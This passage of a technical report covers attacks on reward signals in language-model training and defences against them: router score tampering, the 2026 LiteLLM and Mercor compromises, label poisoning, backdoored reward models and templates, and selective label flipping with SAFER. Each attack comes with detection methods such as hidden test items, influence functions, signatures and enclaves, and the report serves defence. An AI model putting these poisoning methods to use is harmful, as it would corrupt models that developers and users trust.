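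This weakens two of the three defences. A policy gate could reject a score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it has no list of approved numbers to compare 0.35 with. Anomaly screening could look for odd patterns across many scores, but it could miss a swap of two scores within a group, which leaves the group's average and spread unchanged. The log is more useful for scores than for commands. Malicious commands may have done their damage before a developer reads the log, but a developer who learns that a router altered scores can rescore the logged responses and train again from an earlier version of the policy. At the 1.26 kilobytes per entry that Crosley reports, a log of 80,000 scores would take only about 100 megabytes.

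Attackers who alter scores also have to do it repeatedly, because one false score has almost no effect on a policy, unlike a malicious command, which can give an attacker control of a computer on its own. Changing 1% of 80,000 scores means changing 800, so a developer with a trusted copy of the grader could probably detect the tampering by rescoring a few hundred randomly chosen outputs.

### The LiteLLM compromise

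An attacker can also get inside a router that the developer runs. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public site for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used on its own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

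LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more plausible, because LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if all of them fetched a malicious version.

The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a website with a name like LiteLLM's. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made it start an endless series of processes, which crashed the computer and exposed the malware. Without the bug, it might have stayed online for longer.

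Both versions had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's router. Code there could have read and rewritten every reply, including scores. LiteLLM's account describes only the theft of secrets.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. An intruder used the key on 10 October to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October used the company's release system to publish a malicious version. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier that week.

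This malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which of Amazon's AI models the stolen credentials gave access to. That suggests the attacker wanted free computing rather than influence over anyone's training. LiteLLM's release system had signed the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

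### The Mercor breach

The labelling vendor Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and the hackers' claims. Mercor had not confirmed them by 6 April, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

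The thieves may also have obtained AI companies' labelling instructions and training methods. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach.

There appears to be no public report of altered labels or scores in the Mercor breach or either LiteLLM compromise. Tampering can't be ruled out, because someone who can copy a database can sometimes edit it too, and a few changed labels could go unnoticed. But the known motives point to theft. Lapsus$ was auctioning the data and had nothing obvious to gain from secretly making Meta's next model worse.

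The stolen data could still help someone corrupt labels later. Labelling instructions show what a developer rewards and what its reviewers look for. Identity documents could help a fraudster open labelling accounts in other people's names.

### Which developers are exposed

Developers who reach a judge model through a chain of resellers are the most exposed, because they don't know who handles their scores. They are more likely to be small teams looking for low prices, or teams in countries where the large providers restrict access, than leading laboratories. A developer who uses a large provider directly avoids these intermediaries but still depends on the provider's security and its choice of grader version. On Amazon Bedrock, exposure depends on whether the customer's code fetches scores from outside.

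A developer that runs the grader on its own machines avoids most of the failures in this section, because it doesn't rely on an outside router or grader host. Timeouts and malware are still possible. According to Microsoft's analysis, which Martin cites, the October version of LiteLLM ran its malware whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware also loaded tools for controlling the computer remotely. Much training software runs on Python, so an attacker with those tools might have been able to change an in-house grader, its scores or the training code.

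A developer may not know that LiteLLM is installed, because other AI software installs it automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version available. Developers who had pinned a specific version, or who waited three days before installing new releases, would have avoided the malicious versions in both March and October.

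## Checking labellers and graders

Pinning software versions keeps out a malicious release, but it doesn't protect against a labeller who lies or a reward model that learned from false labels. To find those, a developer has to check the labels and scores against something outside them, such as a known answer, a second opinion or a small set of trusted comparisons. An attacker who knows where the outside information comes from can often get around the check.

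### Hidden test items

A developer or vendor can check a labeller by mixing tasks with known answers into their ordinary work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes this as the most common quality check in paid crowdsourcing. It easily catches someone who clicks at random, because they get about half the test items wrong.

Testing labellers with randomly chosen items is much worse at catching someone who lies about only one topic. Suppose the topic makes up 2% of tasks and the labeller reverses every label on it. The chance that 50 test items all miss the topic is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. For a 99% chance of at least one item on the topic, the test needs 228 items.

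Honest labellers make mistakes too, so one test item on the topic a labeller lies about is not enough to expose them. Honest labellers who get 5% of test items wrong make about 11 mistakes on 228 random items, give or take 3. The liar makes about 15 or 16, which is not unusual enough to prove lying.

Weighting the test towards sensitive topics solves most of this problem. If ten of the 50 items concern the liar's topic, an honest labeller gets three or more of them wrong only about 1% of the time, while the liar gets nine or ten wrong. Even a liar who reverses only half the labels on the topic would get at least three wrong about 95% of the time.

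The developer still has to guess which topics to test. Drug dosages, elections and the developer's own products are obvious candidates. But testing a labeller on ten items for each of 100 topics would take 1,000 items, which is more work than many labellers do on a project. Testing each labeller on a few topics and changing the topics often would take less work.

Good test items are also hard to write. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers must be nearly certain and that the items must look like ordinary tasks. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred items. To find them, they had a reward model pick the comparisons it was most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the top tenth of comparisons ranked by confidence.

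They then tested 90 people on Prolific. Some test items were real comparisons, and others contained an obvious instruction, such as "select the first option". The real comparisons separated accurate labellers from inaccurate ones better than the obvious instructions did.

Test items must have an answer that is certain, but few comparisons about contested politics or rival products do, so the tests poorly cover subjects an attacker might want to slant. A biased reward model could also select bad test items that make honest labellers look wrong. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts filter its choices.

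Tests change how hard labellers work. In the mathematical model by Liu, Cai and colleagues, a labeller earns a bonus for passing a test. With more test items, a careful labeller is more certain to pass and can save effort by aiming just above the pass mark. The variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Increasing the test from 50 items to 200 cuts the variance by a little more than half. If the labeller's effort stayed the same, the variance would shrink exponentially.

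*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied tests that workers could recognise as tests. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further.

Labellers can defeat hidden tests by sharing what they see and learning to recognise the test items, which recur more often than ordinary tasks because a project has far fewer of them. Checco and colleagues simulated this using records of 76,183 judgements by 230 workers. The colluding workers could ignore about half the questions and still stay above the 70% pass mark. The simulation assumed that everyone colluded, and the researchers expect the time saved to be negligible if only 10% of workers do. Raising the share of test items from 4.4% to 12.4% of the questions would make collusion harder, but they estimate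 it would add 54% to the labelling cost.

The same researchers also showed real workers which questions were tests. The workers spent longer on those questions but were no less accurate on the others. Most people may therefore not use such knowledge to cheat, although a saboteur would.

Developers can test graders in a similar way, by sending responses of known quality among the ordinary ones. They can also test a grader without knowing a response's quality, by sending it two copies that differ only in a brand name. The claims in the response must be equally true of both brands. If one brand scores higher across many pairs, the grader is biased. This test is cheap enough to run thousands of times, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test responses.

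### Repeated labelling

Asking several people the same question helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of three independent labellers gives a corrupt label 10% of the time, the majority is corrupt 2.8% of the time. If all three copy their answers from one compromised source, the figure goes back to 10%. It is also 10% if only two of them share the source, because the third can never outvote them.

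A simple majority vote counts careless and careful labellers equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each labeller's reliability and the right answers together, without an answer key. It first takes the majority's choices as provisional answers and counts how often each labeller matches them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the labellers who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

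Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana prefers response 1, and the others prefer response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be better at the start, the comparison is:

response 1 is better: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

response 2 is better: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

Response 1 is therefore better with probability 0.144/0.180, or 80%, so Ana's label outweighs the majority's. The full method keeps a table called a confusion matrix for each labeller, which also records habits such as choosing "tie" too often.

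The method copes well with a labeller who lies all the time. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, because the method can reverse their votes. But if an otherwise 90% accurate labeller lies only on a topic that makes up 2% of tasks, their overall accuracy is still 88.4%. The method then gives their votes nearly full weight, even on that topic. Estimating reliability separately for each topic would help, but it requires many more repeated labels.

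Collusion is a more serious problem, because the method assumes that labellers err independently. If colluding labellers outvote the honest ones on the starting comparisons, each repetition makes the colluders look more reliable and the honest labellers less so. The labels would also fit equally well if every answer were reversed and everyone who seemed 90% accurate were 10% accurate, so the developer has to assume that most labellers are honest or supply some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples as a starting point when combining the verdicts of two language models. Some newer methods for AI judges drop the independence assumption and estimate the biases that judges share, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026).

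*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene steps to preference labels and gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable labellers disagreed. One of its datasets had 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on that dataset with ordinary DPO beat an older GPT-4 on 43.7% of a set of hard prompts, and the paper's method raised this to 46.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1% but improved results on another benchmark.

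These tests involved inconsistent labellers, not attackers. A low reliability score may not justify dismissing a labeller, because the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

### Paying for honest answers

When there is no answer key, a developer can use peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two labellers whenever they agree, but they could collect every payment by both always choosing the first response.

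A better version compares agreement on the same task with agreement on different tasks:

bonus = agreement on the same comparison − agreement between different comparisons

Suppose two labellers are each right 80% of the time, and the better response appears first half the time. They agree on 68% of shared comparisons, and their labels on unrelated comparisons would match 50% of the time, so the bonus is the difference, 18 points. If both always choose the first response, both figures are 100% and the bonus is zero.

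*Carrot and Stick* (2024) presents a form of peer prediction for pairwise comparisons. According to the paper, honesty can be an equilibrium in mechanisms that use several tasks, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. This equilibrium can also pay each person more than any other. These results depend on assumptions about what the labellers know. If both labellers in the example chose the longer response, or both asked the same chatbot, they would agree on every shared comparison but match on about half of unrelated ones. Their bonus would be 50 points, nearly three times what they would earn by reading carefully.

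People do find such shortcuts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an early experiment in which MTurk workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people given no incentive to be honest. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the result may not carry over to labelling, where people might need an incentive to put in the effort of reading two long responses. Peer prediction also does little to stop a saboteur, who may not care about the bonus.

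### Labellers who want to influence the model

Some labellers may exaggerate their preferences to influence the finished model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by lying. They showed that a recent method for combining diverse preferences can produce an almost arbitrarily bad model when just one labeller lies. In their example, that labeller claims to care strongly about a feature of the responses that nobody really cares about.

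With k labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. Both can leave most labellers very dissatisfied.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each labeller's preferences separately and taking the median. Suppose three people want the reward for brevity to be 2, 3 and 4. If the third claims to want 100, the average rises from 3 to 35, but the median stays at 3. Under further assumptions about the available policies, using the median leaves labellers little reason to lie. But this guarantee is useful only when there are many more labellers than features and each labeller makes many comparisons. InstructGPT had 40 labellers, while a reward model may use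 thousands of features.

### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer who can't find the false labels can try to limit their effect. Noise-corrected DPO assumes that a known fraction ε of labels flipped at random, and changes the loss on each comparison:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 10%, training multiplies the loss on the given label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the loss on clean labels. In the earlier example, this correction would raise the score gap from 1.4 points to the correct 2.

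The developer has to know ε, and ε has to be the same everywhere. If the developer assumes ε is 10% but labellers agree on an easy question 95% of the time, the correction implies that 106% of clean labels would favour the winner, which no score gap can produce. As shown earlier, the correction also backfires against an attacker who reverses one whole topic.

Corruption-robust methods make the weaker assumption that only a limited share of the data is corrupted, and they let the attacker choose which data to corrupt. Of the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues list, one allows changes to both responses and labels, and two allow only flipped labels. A limit on the total still can't protect a small topic. If the method tolerates 1% corruption and the topic makes up 0.5% of the data, an attacker can reverse every label on it without exceeding the limit. A guarantee about average performance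 could hold even if the policy failed completely on that topic.

For simple policies, a developer can calculate how hard a particular attack would be. Yang and colleagues proved that the attacker needs at least this many flips:

pull of the honest data at the attacker's target policy / (2β)

If the pull is 20 and β is 0.1, an attack needs at least 100 flipped labels to reach the target policy exactly. The developer has to specify the policy they fear before calculating this minimum, and the proof does not cover large language models.

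A training method that passes a test with random flips may still fail against an attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned comparisons when they chose the most influential ones.

Filters that remove unusual training examples did not solve this. Some were designed for image classifiers, where the model's internal representations of poisoned examples tend to be separate from those of clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned and the backdoor worked.

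### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Reward models have no common scale, so the developer has to adjust their scores before combining them, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt. Suppose a response's adjusted scores are 0 from two uncorrupted models and 3 from a corrupted one. The corrupted model raises the average to 1, but the median and the lowest score are still 0.

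Taking the lowest score protects against a model that inflates scores, but it lets any one model lower the final score. If the corrupted model gives −3, the lowest score is −3 and the median is still 0. With three models, the median is safer as long as only one is corrupt.

The models also need different training data. Three models trained on the same poisoned labels may score strange responses differently, which helps reveal reward hacking, but they will probably all learn the poisoned preference.

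The measured gains from combining judges vary widely. A majority vote among three judges did little against the worst of Ding and colleagues' edited instructions. In a small test by Tong and colleagues, averaging the weights of two backdoored judges almost completely undid the attack.

### Tracing a score to its labels

An influence function estimates how a reward model would change if one training label counted slightly more. The developer needs a small set of trusted comparisons, and calculates:

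influence = −(gradient on the trusted set) × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training label)

A gradient measures how changing the model's weights would change its loss. H⁻¹ adjusts for the shape of the loss around the trained model. If the influence is positive, counting the label more heavily in training would make the model worse on the trusted set, so the label is suspect. The developer can also replace the trusted set with a single strange score to find the labels that contributed most to it.

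*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) made influence functions practical for an 8-billion-parameter reward model by compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took about 90 seconds.

The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in one training set to favour long responses, and 4.17% in another to favour flattering ones. Given one biased and one unbiased label chosen at random, the method would rank the biased one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and the other statistical methods they tried gave about 60%.

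They also looked for mistakes in Anthropic's original labels. People checked the 100 labels that the method considered most harmful, and another 100 chosen at random:

| Comparisons checked | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Finding 47 wrong labels by random checking would take about 360 checks.

The method worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, but they had to suit the problem. To find a bias towards long responses, the researchers built a trusted set in which the better response was short. When they took the trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by choosing a topic that the trusted set doesn't cover, or by corrupting the trusted set itself.

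### Searching inside a reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features represent ideas people can recognise. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied one to reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. The list had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

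The researchers looked for features that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and asked GPT-4o how relevant each was to safety. This left 32 features, including one that was active on text that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. They used these features to score how strongly each comparison taught the reward model to prefer safe responses.

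Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the smaller model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger model's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing 10% helped less. The researchers think removing more also discards rare borderline cases that the model needs.

The same ranking is more useful to an attacker. Here the researchers flipped labels in the smaller model's training data, choosing either random comparisons or those that taught safety most strongly:

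| Labels flipped | Safety accuracy, random choice | Safety accuracy, chosen with SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% |

The model's accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90% under the chosen flips, so a general test would not have revealed the damage. To use SAFER this way, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it.

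SAFER finds comparisons that do little to teach safety, but their labels are not always wrong. A correct label that favours a helpful answer over a needless refusal might score low. A developer would do better to have someone read the low-scoring comparisons before deleting them. The developer also has to choose what to search for, and a search for safety features would probably miss a bias towards one brand of shoes.

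### Choosing what to audit

Audits can greatly improve a policy trained with a flawed grader, as they did in Moya and colleagues' experiment, but expert time is limited. A developer with time for 300 audits could choose 150 at random, which would give an unbiased estimate of how common errors are and might reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Another 100 could cover ten sensitive topics, with ten responses each. The last 50 could go to the labels or scores that look most suspicious based on influence functions, disagreement between graders or user complaints.

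The developer has to keep these groups separate when estimating an error rate. Nearly half of the most suspicious labels in the experiment by Min and colleagues were wrong, but that share is a poor estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset. To combine the groups, the developer can weight each audited response by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Auditors should compare responses to the same prompt, because training depends on the differences between their scores. An auditor who sees only one response may accept its score of 0.8 without learning that a better response got 0.3. The developer should choose which items to audit after the labels or scores arrive, using random numbers that the vendor can't predict. Otherwise a dishonest vendor could do careful work on only those items.

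An auditor should not share the grader's mistakes. If the grader and the auditor are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the auditor repeats a tenth of the grader's errors. If half of each one's errors instead come from a shared source, such as the same training data, the auditor repeats about 53% of the grader's errors.

Checking a grader against a judge from another company may not reveal its bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 ranked sets of four responses, some of which were deliberately biased. When it ranked a biased response first and an unbiased one last, Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed 99.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 99.4% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that GPT-4.1 was a reliable judge. The biased responses may have been better in other ways, but a developer who used the other two judges as auditors would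 still not have learned about the bias.

For important topics, it is better to use a human expert whom the labelling vendor neither recruits nor pays. The expert should judge the responses before seeing the grader's scores, since people tend to move towards suggestions they have seen. The expert should also look up facts in original sources, because the judgements of two people who rely on the same chatbot are not independent.

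### Honest minorities

These checks can also reduce the influence of people who sincerely disagree. If 20% of labellers hold a minority view and three random labellers judge each comparison, the minority view wins the majority vote in only 10.4% of comparisons, just as a group of attackers with 20% of the accounts would. Peer prediction pays people less for unusual opinions, and taking the median can leave a minority with no influence on the result. If 60% of people want the reward for formality to be 0 and 40% want it to be 10, the median is 0.

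The method Huang and colleagues tested has a similar effect. Ties rose from 12% of comparisons under simple voting to 29% on one dataset and 32% on the other. They then left those ties out of the training. They describe this as removing ambiguous and noisy data, and say their estimate of the "true" preference does not mean that one answer is objectively correct. But some of the omitted comparisons may have recorded real differences between groups of people.

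The objection is weak for questions that the guidelines settle, such as whether a refund deadline is correct. A labeller who keeps getting the deadline wrong is giving bad labels, even if they are sincere. The objection is much stronger when the developer asks for opinions, because an unusual opinion is then a faithful label. A developer should therefore use test items only for questions with settled answers, and ask a labeller who fails a test to explain their answer before withholding pay.

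On matters of opinion, the developer can train on every vote instead of just the majority's choice. A 60–40 split then teaches a reward model a score gap of only 0.4 points, which is small enough that the policy can still produce either kind of response. The developer should also check who the labellers are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a platform's contracting process can select which labellers take part, so a minority may be missing before any check begins.

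Keeping minority votes also keeps the votes of attackers who pretend to be a minority. If the labels are identical, no statistical method can tell attackers from a real minority, and the developer needs evidence about the accounts. The damage is limited, however. A group that controls a random 20% of the votes and reverses all of them would reduce a correct score gap of 2 points to about 1, but not reverse it.

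## Securing the source and delivery of scores

Careful checks on labellers and graders achieve little if someone can change the scores afterwards. Digital signatures and related tools let a developer check where a score or file came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. These tools can't show whether a score is right, so a dishonest labeller's choices and a backdoored reward model's scores can still carry valid signatures.

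### What a signed score must cover

The grader host signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For a score, this would work as follows:

1. The training code picks a random one-time number and sends it with the prompt and response.
2. The grader host computes the score. It writes a record containing the prompt, response, grader version, score, time and one-time number.
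3. The host computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if even one character of the record changes, and signs the hash.
4. The router passes the score, the other new details and the signature back.
5. The training code rebuilds the record, using its own copies of the prompt, response and one-time number. It rejects the score if the signature doesn't match.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposed a similar format for ordinary replies from language models. Leaving any item out of a signed score would allow a different attack:

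| Item left out | Attack that then works |
|---|---|
| Score | The router changes 0.85 to 0.35 |
| Response | The router swaps the signed scores of two responses to the same prompt |
| Prompt | The router asks the grader to judge the response as an answer to a different question |
| Grader version | The router sends the request to an older, weaker grader that the same host still runs |
| Time | A thief uses a stolen key after the host has withdrawn it, and the signature looks like an old one |
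| One-time number | The router reuses an earlier signed score for the same response |

The grader version has to identify the scoring instructions and prompt template as well as the weights, since a change to any of them can change the score. The timestamp protects less than the other items, because someone who steals the signing key can write a false date. An independent record of when each signature first appeared would expose the false date.

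The grader host also has to refuse to sign two scores for the same one-time number. Otherwise, a router could resubmit a request and pass on the highest score. Suppose a judge model gives a response 0.75 on 70% of runs and 1.0 on the rest. A router that submitted the same request five times, with the same one-time number, would have an 83% chance of getting at least one signed score of 1.0.

A router could also remove the signature, and the training code might accept the score anyway. Guan's format lets the client mark signatures as required, so that an honest service returns an error if it can't supply one. The training code still has to reject unsigned scores. Signatures can't stop a router from blocking requests, so a default score of 0 for failures would still be dangerous.

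Signing adds little overhead. In Guan's prototype, which used a simulated model on a single machine, checking an ordinary reply took a median of about 0.5 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 80,000 scores would take 40 seconds. The main obstacle is that grader hosts have to sign their replies, and no major provider did so when Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers.

### Signed files and build records

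A publisher can sign a reward model or preference dataset in the same way, by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. A developer who downloads the files can then tell whether the hosting site or anyone else has changed them.

The list must include the prompt template, settings and loading code. Fogel and colleagues planted their backdoors in templates without changing the weights, so a signature on the weights alone would have stayed valid. They also note that original publishers usually release full-size weights, which volunteers convert into the smaller files that many people use. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most popular converted format. The original publisher's signature doesn't match a converted file, so the developer has to trust whoever converted it or convert the weights themselves.

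Signing a dataset makes later changes to it detectable. If a labelling vendor signs each delivery, anyone who edits the stored labels afterwards will invalidate the signature. Signing does not detect errors that were already present, so a signed copy of UltraFeedback would have passed verification despite its roughly 2,000 faulty examples.

Software needs a further check, because the program people install is usually built from source code by an automated system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording this process. At its first build level, the publisher supplies a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents them from accessing its signing keys. Fogel and colleagues point out that templates for open models have no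 equivalent guarantee.

A build record would help against an attacker who has stolen only the credentials for publishing a package, because the attacker couldn't produce a valid record from the official build service. The attackers behind LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 apparently had only such credentials. A build record would have helped less against the separate attack on LiteLLM in October 2026, when an intruder published through the company's own release system, because the record could have correctly named that system as the builder.

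Developers can protect themselves from a bad new release by pinning versions. Pinning a file's hash is safer than pinning its name, because a publisher or intruder can put a different file under the same name. But pinning also keeps old faults in place. A developer who pinned LiteLLM in July 2026 and never updated would have missed the August fix for the flaw that exposed provider keys. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before adopting ordinary updates, but to install urgent security fixes sooner, after reviewing them.

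### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as the person who can edit it. In an append-only log, each new entry changes a running hash:

new hash = hash(previous hash, new entry)

If someone alters the 500th score in a log of 80,000, every running hash from that point on changes, so anyone who saved a later hash can detect the edit. The grader host could still show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders need to compare the hashes they have seen.

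For a training run, the developer could log each signed score and send the log's latest hash to an independent party every hour. An intruder could then not rewrite old scores without leaving evidence. The log would also help reveal the use of stolen keys, because a signature dated March that first appears in June is suspicious. It would not stop anyone from adding a false score.

### Proving which grader ran

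A signature alone doesn't show that the grader host ran the grader it named. The host could run a cheaper judge, label the score with the agreed version and sign it. Hardware attestation can prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operating system can't read or alter.

When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement and a one-time number from the client. The client checks that the signature comes from the chip's manufacturer or the cloud platform, and that the measurement matches the program it expects.

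Xie and colleagues built a router this way. Its operator publishes the source code, so a client can rebuild the program and confirm that it gives the same measurement. The operator must also record each version in a public append-only log, so it can't secretly give one client a different program. The client sends no prompts until all these checks pass.

The part of the router that handles readable text has only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to review. The researchers planted ten faults in a test version and asked two coding agents to find them. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for an unprotected router with the same code, so the protection accounted for 2 milliseconds.

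This router would deliver a score unchanged, but it can't show how the grader host produced it. For that, the grader has to run in an enclave too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this setup with a language model of 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a training run would use a grader. The enclave could also hold the key that signs the scores. A valid signature would then show that the score came from the agreed program, as long as the enclave's measurement covered the weights and scoring instructions.

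Attestation requires the developer to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the grader host. Researchers have broken some enclaves by exploiting processor flaws or indirect signals such as patterns of memory use. Most importantly for rewards, attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so a backdoored reward model will still run in an enclave as its publisher intended.

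A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without special hardware. It proves that a computation was correct while keeping data such as the model's weights private. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A reward model needs about one pass per score, so proving 80,000 scores at that speed would take about two years on one machine.

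### Making routers trustworthy

Proofs are more practical for a router's simpler work. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined signed replies from model providers with zero-knowledge proofs of the router's actions. Signing took 3.84 milliseconds on average. It took 22 seconds to prove that the router had chosen an eligible model and 4.2 seconds to prove that it had added only approved text to the request. Some of this can be done while the model is running, and the whole system added about 4 seconds to a reply, or 0.11 seconds if the router kept the same model throughout a conversation.

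A developer who wants scores can avoid most of this overhead by naming one grader and forbidding the router to change requests. The provider's signature is then enough to reveal a change. Yao and colleagues assume that providers are honest and don't collude with the router, so their system would not catch a provider that lies about which model it ran.

People also need a reason to adopt security tools. A provider that signs its replies has to do the extra work, while much of the benefit goes to customers who reach it through someone else's router. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses this by introducing existing protections in phases, each meant to benefit its adopters straight away. Its prototype works with LiteLLM, which has more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged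 software, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. The proposal reports that the prototype improves users' privacy with "acceptable overhead". That is encouraging for ordinary use, but a training run that sends tens of thousands of scoring requests would need its own measurements.

### Testing which model is answering

Without signatures or attestation, a developer can still look for signs that a service is running the wrong model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare text from a service with text from a trusted copy of the model. They measure how similar the texts are within each set and between the two sets:

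distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the tester can shuffle the texts between the sets many times and see how often chance alone gives a distance at least as large. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

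A difference doesn't prove fraud, because providers can have honest reasons to compress a model or change its settings. A service that substitutes another model only some of the time is also much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers. They also warned that a provider could recognise test questions and answer only those with the real model. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends enclaves.

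Newer tests have improved on this. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, after allowing for legitimate differences in configuration. With 200 requests and 10% of answers coming from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, adjusted to allow for the same differences, detected nothing on short answers. But *API-TAIL* failed completely, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was an older model of the same size and family.

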